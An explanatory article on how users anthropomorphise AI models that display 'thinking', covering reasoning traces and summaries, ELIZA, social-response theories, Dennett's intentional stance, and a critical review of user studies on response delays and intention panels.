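# Anthropomorphism in how users interpret AI models that "think", and how user studies measure it

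## Why people see thought in a machine that talks

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, especially mental ones such as intention, feeling or understanding, to something that is not human. People do this with storms, cars and pets, and since the 1960s they have done it with computer programs that answer in sentences. The term does not imply that the attribution is false. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study when people anthropomorphise, how strongly, and whether it changes how much they trust a machine.

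Chatbots now give people more reason to see thought in them than they used to. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer. Someone who asks a chatbot of this kind a hard question usually sees a pause first, perhaps with a small animation. A panel labeled "Thinking" then appears, with text, often in the first person, about what the question involves or what needs checking. The panel folds away and the answer appears. A thinking display is anything in the interface that presents the system as thinking, from the pause alone to the text in the panel.

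### What the panel contains

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A reasoning model does the same thing while it "thinks", but it writes out its working before the answer. Since each new token depends on the text before it, the working can change the answer.

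In the output of open models, it is easy to see where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a manual page for software that runs such models, describes the format for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as one continuous output: an opening marker, the reasoning, a closing marker, and then the answer. A small program splits the text at the closing marker so that an app can put the two parts in different places. The raw text before the split is the reasoning trace. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, depending on the problem.

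Most users of the big commercial products never see a trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw text. A developer can get a reasoning summary, a shortened and rewritten account of the trace written by a different model. The model that produced the trace never receives the summary. On Anthropic's newer models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and sends a summary only on request. Google, in documentation from June 2026 that predates Gemini 4, describes its summaries as "synthesized versions" of the model's raw thoughts, and these are also off by default. The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, returns the chain of thought itself in a field next to the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

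This describes what outside developers receive, and the companies' own apps can differ. ChatGPT, for instance, has had a side panel that lists stages of thinking alongside web searches, file operations and code runs, mixing text about reasoning with a log of actions the system actually took.

The voice of a summary is partly a matter of choice, and the companies' own samples vary widely. Anthropic's page has two sample summaries that find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 with the same arithmetic. One starts with "Use Euclidean algorithm", followed by three lines of division, while the other starts in the first person with "I need to find the GCD". Google's sample, for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, is much chattier. It includes "My gut tells me to try factoring", finds the solution, and then confirms it three more times by other methods. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about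 the capital of France, mentions Paris's history and art and includes "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", although the answer that follows is only "The capital of France is Paris."

Some panels show short statements of purpose instead of reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning traces, which set out steps towards an answer, from these statements, which many commercial chatbots display, such as "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental". Such a statement contains no steps to check and is closer to how a person introduces themselves. Cox and colleagues note in a footnote that calling the feature "thinking" or "reasoning" does not imply humanlike logic, and researchers dispute whether even a raw trace should be called either.

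The reasoning summary an app displays may also have no connection to the model's reasoning. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that summaries often failed to arrive, leaving their users staring at a loading screen. One developer worked around this by having a second language model write a "fake" summary for the interface whenever the real one came back empty. This is a single anecdote, and nobody knows how common the practice is, but a user of that app would have had no way to notice. Even people who follow the field closely can mistake a summary for the full reasoning. In the forum question *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, someone familiar with the debate over unreadable reasoning took Claude's tidy summaries for the complete chain of thought, until another user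 pointed out that a summariser model had probably written them.

### Speaking, treating and believing

"It's thinking" can be a figure of speech. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, used psychological terms for a carrying mechanism in one of his engines. He said he found them convenient but meant only mechanical action. AI companies write in the same way. OpenAI puts "think" in quotation marks where its developer guide introduces reasoning tokens, but not elsewhere in the guide. On its help page for ChatGPT, it tells users that they can choose "how much ChatGPT thinks".

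A person can treat a system socially without believing it has a mind. They may type "please", apologise for asking a follow-up question, or feel a little rude about closing the window halfway through an answer. Believing the system has a mind means thinking, on reflection, that it understands the question or could be upset by it.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, once gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. A customer who reports that the machine thanked her is using a figure of speech. If she mutters "you're welcome", she is treating it socially. She holds a belief about its mind only if she thinks the machine is grateful, and hardly anybody does. These three responses are easy to distinguish with a cash machine but much harder for an observer to distinguish with a chatbot, because the same sentence ("it worked out what I meant")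 can express any of them.

The Chicago Booth article *are you looking at me* describes brain scans of people considering various objects. The active regions were the ones that people use to work out what others have in mind. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago's business school, concluded that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". The result suggests that people use the same mental tools to think about objects and other people, but it does not show that anyone in the scanner would have defended the claim that an object had a mind. Readers absorbed in a novel presumably use those tools too, while knowing that the characters do not exist.

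*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 article about robots, reserves "humanlikeness" for features that a designer builds in and "anthropomorphism" for the conclusion that an observer draws. If a model pauses for a few seconds and the panel then shows "wait, let me check that", the wording is humanlike no matter who reads it, but whether anthropomorphism occurs depends on the reader.

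### ELIZA, and what people remember of it

The standard historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in 1966. The program looked for keywords in what a user typed, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule that broke the sentence up and reassembled it as a reply, swapping words such as "my" for "your". With a script called DOCTOR, which imitated a psychotherapist, it could answer "my boyfriend made me come here" with "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or something the user had typed earlier.

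Weizenbaum explained why he had his program play a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker.

The record on ELIZA consists of a working program, a published account of its rules, and Weizenbaum's testimony about how people reacted. In the 1966 paper he wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many subjects there were or describe a procedure. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Informal observation is weak support for such a strong diagnosis, and by then he had become a fierce critic of the idea of computer therapy.

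Weizenbaum is also the source of the best-known story, in which a secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA alone. In his version, she had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, though popular retellings say the machine fooled her. Even if it happened as he told it, the story shows someone treating a program socially, and perhaps wanting privacy, but it is poor evidence that she believed the program had a mind. His daughter Miriam later criticised his telling because she thought he had missed the woman's need for an outlet for her feelings.

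Other observers saw different behaviour. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the phrase "ELIZA effect", reported in 1984 that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program because they wanted to preserve the illusion, while others tried to expose it as a mere machine. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, argues that the illusion breaks easily and that longer sessions usually turn into play. None of them ran a controlled experiment, so the ELIZA stories are best read as a source of hypotheses.

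### Three factors: knowledge, control and company

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why a person anthropomorphises one thing and not another, or does so on one day and not the next.

One reason is cognitive. People know a lot about other people and themselves, and this knowledge comes to mind quickly. When they meet an unfamiliar agent, they reason from the human case by default, then correct for the differences if they know what those are and make the effort. Any resemblance to a person brings this knowledge to mind more easily. For robots, the article on humanlikeness lists body shape, voice, gestures, and a sense that the robot belongs to one's own group.

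Another factor is effectance, the psychologists' term for the wish to understand and predict the things one deals with. This wish grows when a thing behaves unpredictably or when a lot depends on predicting it. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes a test in which Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people read about gadgets whose behaviour was either easy or hard to predict. Readers saw the hard-to-predict ones in significantly more human terms. The influence seems to run both ways, since people who see a thing in human terms also come to find it more predictable.

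The remaining factor is the wish for company. People who lack human contact have more reason to look for company elsewhere, and in later experiments Epley and his colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets.

All three apply to a model that pauses and then writes "wait, let me check that". People write this when they notice a possible mistake, and most readers have done so themselves, so the human explanation comes easily to mind. A machine-learning engineer also knows a second explanation, that the model learned to produce such phrases because text containing them tends to end in better answers, and can use it to correct the first. Most users know only the first. The pause adds uncertainty. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the Italian edition of a guide for developers, warns that users may see an agent stay silent for minutes, and recommends showing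 the short notes that the model writes between steps. People want to know what an agent is doing when it goes silent and a deadline is approaching. And a user who is alone at night, talking about a quarrel with a friend, has a reason to hear care in the model's words that a user debugging a spreadsheet does not.

A line of text in the panel shows the user what is going on, which should reduce uncertainty and with it one motive for anthropomorphising. But if the line reads like a person talking, it also brings to mind what the user knows about people, which encourages anthropomorphising. Epley and colleagues give no formula for combining these factors, so a designer would have to run an experiment to find out which effect is stronger. Psychologists have since used these ideas to build questionnaires that aim to measure how prone a person is to see minds in things.

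### Manners towards computers

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, started from the observation that people apply social rules to computers while denying that computers are anything like people. He and his colleagues set out the idea in a 1994 paper, *Computers Are Social Actors*. They took findings from the psychology of human relations, replaced one of the humans with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held.

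People often apply the same social rules to computers as they do to other people. Those who had worked with a computer rated it more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they would be polite to a colleague who asked for feedback in person. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, participants did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. Voices triggered gender stereotypes, with participants finding a tutor program more informative about love and relationships when it had a female voice, and better on technical subjects when it had a male voice. A label alone could also affect judgments. Viewers rated identical news segments higher when the television set was labeled "News Television" than when it was labeled "News and Entertainment Television".

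In 2000 Nass and Youngme Moon offered an explanation based on Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. Certain cues (words as output, responses to what the user does, a job that people normally do) trigger a familiar social script. People follow the script and overlook signs that it does not fit. This does not depend on believing that the computer is a person, since participants agreed, when asked directly, that it is not one and that nobody should treat it as one.

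There is some evidence that attention matters, as it should if inattention is the cause. Eun-Ju Lee found in 2010 that people liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when she gave them a second task to do at the same time.

The early results may no longer hold, though. When Evelien Heyselaar directly repeated one of the original studies some thirty years later, participants no longer reacted to a desktop computer as they would to a person. The effect may depend on novelty. Or, as Andrew Gambino and colleagues have suggested, people who use a technology for years may develop scripts specific to it and no longer need the ones they use with other people. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and use far more language, so the failed replication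 does not show whether people react to chatbots as they would to a person, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings from the 1990s apply to them.

On Nass's account, a user who reads "wait, let me check that" responds as they would to a conscientious colleague. They wait patiently, give credit for the care, and perhaps check the answer less closely because somebody seems to have checked it already. Users can respond this way without believing that the model has a mind, and might even reject the idea, so a questionnaire that asked only about beliefs would miss the response. On Gambino's view, a heavy user who has seen the thinking panel many times may by now have a quite different script, which is to do something else until the answer arrives.

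### When talk of beliefs is justified

Both theories above explain why people anthropomorphise, but neither settles whether they are right to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up that question from the 1970s onwards. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, we calculate from its material make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

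Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Anyone who plays chess can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, whereas nobody can predict them from the state of its circuits, and even its programmers would struggle to do so from the code. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters.

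He thought the stance was justified only where it gives predictions that one could not get more easily some other way. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there correctly predicts that it will stay put, but anyone could predict that without attributing beliefs to it.

Critics reply that behaviour is not enough to show that a system has beliefs. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. It would pass as intelligent for as long as the table covered the conversation, and the intentional stance would predict its replies well, yet it seems absurd to credit it with any thought. Reasoning models are not lookup tables, so the example does not count directly against them, but anyone who finds it convincing will want to know how a model produces its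 behaviour before granting it beliefs.

Dennett's test can at least be applied to the phrase "wait, let me check that". A reader who takes it at face value expects the following text to go over the step again, an error to be more likely to be caught, and the final answer to agree with the result of the check. The reader can test these predictions against a raw trace, but a summary shows only what another model wrote about the trace. Readers may also draw much broader conclusions, such as that the model is worried about being wrong, or that it will remember the slip next week and be more careful. The intentional stance does not justify such conclusions in general. Each one has to lead to correct predictions of its own, and seeing ten successful checks does not yet tell a reader whether the model worries.

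The pause is harder to test than the words. During a long wait, the model may be writing thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, or the server may be busy, and the screen often looks the same in both cases.

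## Waiting for an answer: how delay is read as deliberation

Users cannot see what happens during a pause, so a researcher can add a delay unrelated to the answer and check whether people rate the answer differently. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 American adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month and took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to do studies.

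All participants used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT and was not a reasoning model. A server delayed the start of each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the user sent the prompt. The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone. During the wait, the window showed a pulsing cursor without any label such as "thinking", because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the delay.

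Each participant did three tasks with the same delay throughout. About half did creation tasks: writing a slogan for a school collaboration platform, thinking up activities for students who keep getting distracted, and filling in the middle of an article on learning languages. The others did advice tasks: suggesting ways for a coworker to concentrate at home, looking for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a job offer, and improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist. Afterwards, all participants rated the chatbot's answers as a whole on seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

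### What the longer wait changed

Participants rated several statements, including that the responses "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account". The average rating for this statement was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Ratings after both longer waits were significantly higher than after 2 seconds, but did not differ significantly from each other. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, while the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. The data therefore support a gain in perceived usefulness only for the 9-second wait, although the paper's abstract and NYU Tandon's own account, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, both give the impression that longer waits in general made answers seem more useful.

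The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included trustworthiness. It also did not change how demanding or frustrating people found the work. People sent about as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one, and they copied text from the answers about as often. The number of prompts varied more with the type of task, averaging 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice.

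The 0.33-point gap between the 2-second and 9-second groups is small compared with how much individual ratings varied. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, was about 1.05 points across the two groups, so the effect size is about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison with 20 seconds gives nearly the same result. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than one from the 2-second group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the delay made no difference. Most people in every group agreed that the answers were thoughtful, and it was impossible to tell from a single rating how long the person had waited.

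The finding is also less secure than the paper suggests, because Tan and colleagues corrected for comparing three delays with each other but not for testing seven ratings. A strict correction for the seven ratings would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is right at that threshold, and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) misses it.

### What people said about the pause

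At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed a delay. About 27% of the 2-second group said yes, as did 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. The 140 people who said yes then described in their own words how the delay had affected their use of the chatbot and their view of its answers. Two coders sorted the replies into themes, and one reply could count towards several.

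About 45% of participants said the delay hardly mattered. About 31%, or 43 people, took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 14% suspected a technical problem, including one who wondered whether the internet connection had dropped, and 7% described frustration, anxiety or distraction. Suspicion of a technical problem and frustration both became more common with longer waits.

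The 43 people make up 18% of the whole sample. That figure could be too low because, as Tan and colleagues point out, someone who took the pause for thinking might not have called it a delay, and would then never have seen the follow-up question. It could also be too high, since the question listed "thoughtfulness" among the qualities that the delay might have affected, which could have suggested the idea to people.

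"Thinking or processing" also covers very different beliefs. One participant wrote that the AI "was gathering information to formulate a thoughtful response", which sounds like a description of a conscientious assistant. Another, in the 20-second group, had assumed that a long answer simply took "a little time to generate". This participant was wrong about the cause, since the server was delaying the answer, but the explanation describes a machine with a lot of text to produce. It belongs to Dennett's design stance and attributes no thought to the chatbot.

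### From a thoughtful answer to a thinking machine

Tan and colleagues suggest that people took the pause as a sign of deliberation, as they might with another person, and therefore found the answers more thoughtful. The ratings differed by delay, and some people mentioned deliberation, but the researchers did not test whether the people who mentioned it gave the higher ratings.

The rating used a single statement about the responses. People call a gift or a report thoughtful without thinking it has a mind, and the second half of the statement, about the nuances of the task, concerns the quality of the text. The study included no anthropomorphism scale, so it cannot show whether a longer wait made anyone more likely to think the chatbot understands or intends things.

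Other explanations don't require people to attribute a mind to the AI model. In a 2004 experiment, Justin Kruger and colleagues showed people two paintings by the same artist and told them that one had taken 4 hours and the other 18. People preferred the painting they were told had taken longer. They were judging quality by effort, which people can also do with something that has no mind, such as a stew that has cooked all day. The wait may also have changed how participants read the answer. Five of them, all in the 9-second group, said they had used the time for things like planning their next question, and someone who has just reread the instructions may see more in an answer. The cause is even harder to identify in commercial products, where text often accompanies the wait, although Cox and colleagues found that people took "thinking" time as a sign of effort there too.

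The participants all used the same model but wrote their own prompts, so they did not all read the same answers. Random assignment should even out such differences, but the researchers excluded 63 people after assigning them because their typical delay exceeded the intended one by more than 20%. That rule allowed an overshoot of 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group. A 3-second wait for the model to start would therefore disqualify someone only in the fastest group, and long conversations can make a model slower to start. The final groups were almost equal in size (79, 80 and 81 people), which is reassuring unless the researchers recruited extra people to fill the gaps. Losing a fifth of the sample this way is a real weakness when the effect is so small.

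### Earlier studies, in which waiting mostly hurt

Designers have traditionally treated delay as a problem. Guidelines going back to the 1960s held that a pause of about 4 seconds breaks a user's train of thought and that attention drifts after about 10. Many later studies looked for ways to hide the wait. In *Making Time Fly* (2021), for instance, Abbas, Gadiraju and colleagues gave people small tasks, such as labelling images, while they waited for a chatbot. On simple information searches, people given these tasks guessed that a 32-second wait had lasted about 9 seconds. The study measured how the wait felt, but not whether it made the answer seem better.

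The clearest contrary result comes from Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In one of their seven studies, 486 people read sales forecasts that supposedly came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and were told whether each had arrived quickly or slowly. They rated the colleague's slow forecasts as far more accurate than the quick ones, 4.85 against 3.34 on a 7-point scale. They rated the algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its quick ones, 4.69 against 4.91. People thought that both the slow colleague and the slow algorithm had put in more effort, but they treated that effort as a sign of accuracy only for the colleague. About 80% considered forecasting hard for a person, and about the same share considered it easy for an algorithm, so the algorithm's delay did not suggest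 care.

In another study, 236 people saw an algorithm's football predictions, described to each person as either all fast or all slow. Participants rated the slow predictions lower from the start, and the gap widened over the 12 predictions. However, they only read phrases such as "after a lengthy period" and did not actually wait.

Delay can also lower satisfaction with a chatbot. In *From Seconds to Sentiments*, Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) showed 214 students a recording of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot. Satisfaction averaged 5.67 out of 7 when the chatbot replied instantly, 5.62 when it took 5 seconds, and 4.40 when it took 20. Adding animated dots to the 20-second version raised the rating to 5.45, apparently because the dots gave viewers a stronger sense of human contact.

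Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) tested spoken conversation in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*. Their 54 participants talked to nine characters in virtual reality, each run by a language model and answering after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters waited in silence, participants found the slowest ones less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again. Other characters acted out thinking during the wait by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see...". At the two longer delays, this made the reply seem to come sooner, but it did not significantly raise competence ratings.

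These results do not directly contradict the newer experiment, because the situations are very different. In speech, 6.5 seconds is a very long silence, and people expect a computer to book a room at once. They may expect even a machine to need a moment to draft a tactful email to a friend. Efendić and colleagues found some support for the idea that perceived difficulty matters in two smaller studies, where people judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones if the task had been described as very difficult. But that result pooled human and algorithmic predictions, and for algorithms alone speed made no significant difference. Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard their tasks seemed for an AI, so their experiment cannot show whether perceived difficulty explains the different results.

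The length of the wait may matter too. Kim and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Youngme Moon, in which people found information from a computer more persuasive after a wait of 5 to 10 seconds than after a shorter or longer one. The usefulness ratings at 9 seconds seem to fit this pattern, but three delays are too few to show how ratings change between them.

### Should a chatbot wait on purpose?

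Tan and colleagues conclude that designers should adjust response time, not only reduce it. They suggest that a writing assistant might delay an answer it could give sooner, and that the pace might depend on the kind of task. A learning app could use the pause to ask students what they expect the answer to include. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) also proposes pauses that adapt to the conversation, so that a chatbot comes across as an active listener.

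The researchers also warn that even a short artificial wait could do harm in healthcare or finance, and that novices may trust slow answers too much. They borrow the term "performative deliberation" from work on manipulative design, where it means faking mental effort so that users overrate a system. They see little need to justify a delay that comes from real computation, but they want users to have an explanation or some control when a delay is meant to influence how they see the answer.

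In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) objects to deliberate delay, calling it a trick that leads users to believe the AI is working harder than it is. He worries about people who already treat chatbots as sentient and become attached to them. He wants answers as fast as possible, and argues that researchers who discover that users hold a false belief should correct it instead of designing around it.

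Elgan overstates the finding when he says that participants generally preferred the slower answers, since only two of seven ratings changed. He also mentions the warning about undue trust but leaves out the call for transparency. His main objection still holds. A user who mistakes an added pause for deliberation believes that the extra seconds went into the answer, which is false whether or not language models think. The deception also harms honest products. A longer wait for a reasoning model often does mean more intermediate work, but users can no longer learn anything from the wait if some apps fake it.

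A pause can also benefit the user without misleading anyone. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, suggested that a fast response suits a word processor but perhaps not an algorithm that helps someone decide on parole. If the delay works by giving that person time to form their own view, it should still work when they know it was added on purpose. If it works only by making the answer look more considered, it would probably stop working once they knew.

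In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić offers managers a different justification. He argues that algorithmic predictions tend to be more accurate, and suggests calibrating the response time so that staff trust them more. But an adjusted response time doesn't indicate which predictions are right, so it would raise trust in the wrong ones too.

There is little evidence on what happens when a chatbot explains its timing. In an experiment with 194 people, reported in *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) found that an explanation raised trust when the chatbot answered immediately but had no effect when it answered with a delay. Tan and colleagues cite the paper as showing that a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increases trust. In the newer experiment, participants learned its purpose only in the debriefing, after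 they had rated the answers. It is an open question whether a 9-second wait would still make an answer seem more thoughtful to someone who knew that the server was just holding it back, but this would be easy to test.

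## A chatbot that states its intentions before it answers

Unlike Tan and colleagues, who used a pause without words, Cox and colleagues filled the pause with a short statement of the chatbot's intentions. They recruited 234 American adults, with an average age of 45, through Prolific. Each participant told a chatbot about two problems of their own: a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had caused a difficult feeling. In each conversation, the participant sent one message and the chatbot replied with one suggestion.

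Two of the three groups saw a panel with a moving animation for five seconds before the suggestion. For 77 people, the panel's text was about emotional support. For example, someone overwhelmed by too many tasks read that the chatbot aimed to provide "a safe and supportive environment". For another 80 people, the text was about expertise. A participant who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents read about "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The remaining 77 saw no panel.

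GPT-4o wrote both the panel text and the suggestion. For the panel, it was prompted to write a sentence or two on the chatbot's values and intentions without describing the exact reply. The prompt for the suggestion was the same in all three groups. The "thinking" was therefore text written on request, and it did not show how the model produced the advice. The guilty participant was advised to set aside time each week for calls or visits, which is sensible but draws on no identifiable psychological study.

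### How the questionnaire scores empathy

Cox and colleagues took their main ratings from the ten-item questionnaire in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024). Users rate each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six statements measure emotional responsiveness, among them "The system considered my mental state" and "The system expressed emotions". The other four measure understanding and trust. Three of these are about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the system". Each subscale score is the average of its statements. The overall score is 0.6 times emotional responsiveness plus 0.4 times understanding and trust, so every statement counts equally.

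The scale is reliable in the technical sense that it gives consistent results. Its internal consistency, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely answers to its items correlate, is 0.96. When 51 people repeated their ratings twelve weeks later, they gave very similar scores.

The second subscale's name is less clearly justified, because a high score mostly means that users felt understood. Only one of the four statements mentions trust, and that statement fits the subscale worst. In a test with 96 people, the subscale correlated at only 0.30 with one half of an established questionnaire on trust in automated systems, and not at all with the other half.

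The scale also has no statement for a user who dislikes being sympathised with, so an annoyed user can only give low scores on the statements it does include. The researchers started with 100 candidate statements based on interviews with experts. They dropped "The system was patronizing", "The system tried to manipulate me" and "The system appeared to be human-like" because too few of the experts who rated the list considered them relevant to empathy.

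Scores from different studies are hard to compare. The 2024 paper gives reference scores from people who watched animated videos of four systems, ranging from 16.3 for a plain office application to 75.5 for an encouraging robot. But its reference scores for understanding and trust don't fit its formula. They seem to be the sum of the four answers divided by six, which would turn the robot's score of about 74.5 into the printed 49.7. Anyone who relied on the printed figure would conclude that the chatbot without a panel, at 61.7, had seemed more understanding than the robot.

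Scores can also differ between populations. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 200 Chinese participants with 200 mostly European ones. Both samples rated the two empathic systems about the same, but the Chinese sample rated the two plain apps much higher, with median differences of up to 52 points on emotional responsiveness. The Chinese participants may have been reluctant to use the bottom of the scale, although the two samples also came from different recruitment companies. Comparing randomly assigned groups, as the thinking experiment did, avoids this problem.

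### What the displays changed

The averages below combine the habit and feelings conversations.

| Rating | Emotional support | Expertise | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
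| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
| Wish to continue (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

The emotional text significantly raised ratings of the chatbot's emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth compared with no panel. Emotional responsiveness rose by 13.9 points, about half a standard deviation, which is a larger effect than any Tan and colleagues found from delay alone. However, the resulting average of 49.1 is in the middle of the scale, meaning that the average participant who read the emotional text neither agreed nor disagreed that the chatbot was emotionally responsive. Those who saw no panel mildly disagreed on average.

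The expertise text significantly raised only understanding and trust. The displays had no significant effect on competence ratings, respect or the wish to talk to the chatbot again. Cox and colleagues write that participants saw the expertise version as competent, but they base this on written comments.

Conversations about feelings also scored 8.6 points higher on emotional responsiveness than conversations about habits. The emotional text added about 14 points in both, whether people wanted to drink less soda or felt anxious or ashamed.

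One of the published p-values is wrong. For overall empathy, Cox and colleagues report F(2, 230) = 3.48 and p = 0.0033. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and for three groups p follows from it directly:

p = (1 + 2F/230)⁻¹¹⁵

This gives 0.032 for F = 3.48, about ten times the printed value. The printed figure is correct for emotional responsiveness (F = 5.85), so someone probably copied it into the wrong sentence. The effect on overall empathy is still significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But like Tan and colleagues, the researchers did not correct for testing seven ratings, and only emotional responsiveness is below the stricter threshold of 0.007. Warmth (p = 0.0087) is slightly above it, while understanding and trust (p = 0.040) and overall empathy (p = 0.032) are well above it. The test of whether the topic affected the wish to continue contains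 a similar error. Its F = 0.27 should give a p-value of about 0.60 instead of 0.268, but neither value is close to significant.

### Words, waiting and belief

The control group, which saw no panel, probably had a shorter wait. Cox and colleagues state that the five-second panel appeared only in the two thinking groups, and they mention no matching pause for the control group. Any comparison with the control group therefore mixes the effect of the text with those of the animation and the delay. A silent pause can make answers seem more thoughtful, so the delay may account for part of the difference.

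Both thinking groups waited five seconds, so comparing them isolates the effect of the wording. The emotional text scored 9.9 points higher than the expertise text on emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047), and no other rating differed significantly. This one barely significant result is the only evidence that the words matter apart from the wait. The experiment would have been much more informative with an added group that watched an animated panel without text for five seconds.

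Participants may also have been reporting what they had read. The overwhelmed participant read in the emotional panel that their feelings would be "validated and met with empathy". Participants then answered a question about whether the chatbot had considered their mental state. A person could agree because of the panel's text, without forming any view about whether the chatbot had empathy.

The study included questions about belief in chatbots' feelings and intelligence, but the researchers used them as a background check to confirm that the groups were alike. They found no significant differences and published no scores. However, participants answered these questions after both conversations, when the displays could already have influenced them, so the answers can also be treated as an outcome. In that case, displays that made a chatbot seem more empathic did not detectably change what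 people believed about chatbots. This fits the distinction between treating a system socially and believing that it has a mind. The evidence is weak, though, because readers cannot tell without the scores how large a change the test could have missed, and two short exchanges may not be enough to change someone's opinion of chatbots in general.

### Credit for effort, and disappointment

The written comments suggest why the panels worked. One person who saw the emotional text wrote that the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human", and another thought the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances". Several compared it to a friend. People who saw the expertise text were more likely to compare it to something like a search engine or a textbook, but they also credited it with effort. One gained confidence because "it was really processing before responding". Participants who saw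 no panel complained of "minimal effort" and "no interest", although the suggestions they received came from the same prompt as everyone else's.

So a display can apparently make a chatbot seem more trustworthy without making it seem more like a person. Some participants even preferred the expertise version because it was unemotional. Cox and colleagues do not count how many participants had each of these reactions. Their question was also leading, because it asked what effect the "thinking" had on participants' feelings towards the chatbot, which assumes there was one.

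The same text could backfire. A participant who had read the expertise text expected a strategic, personal response, got a basic one, and concluded that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Someone in the emotional group had expected more empathy in the answer itself. Others found the emotional tone excessive when the topic was a habit. The soda drinker's panel, for example, mentioned "their journey towards better hydration habits".

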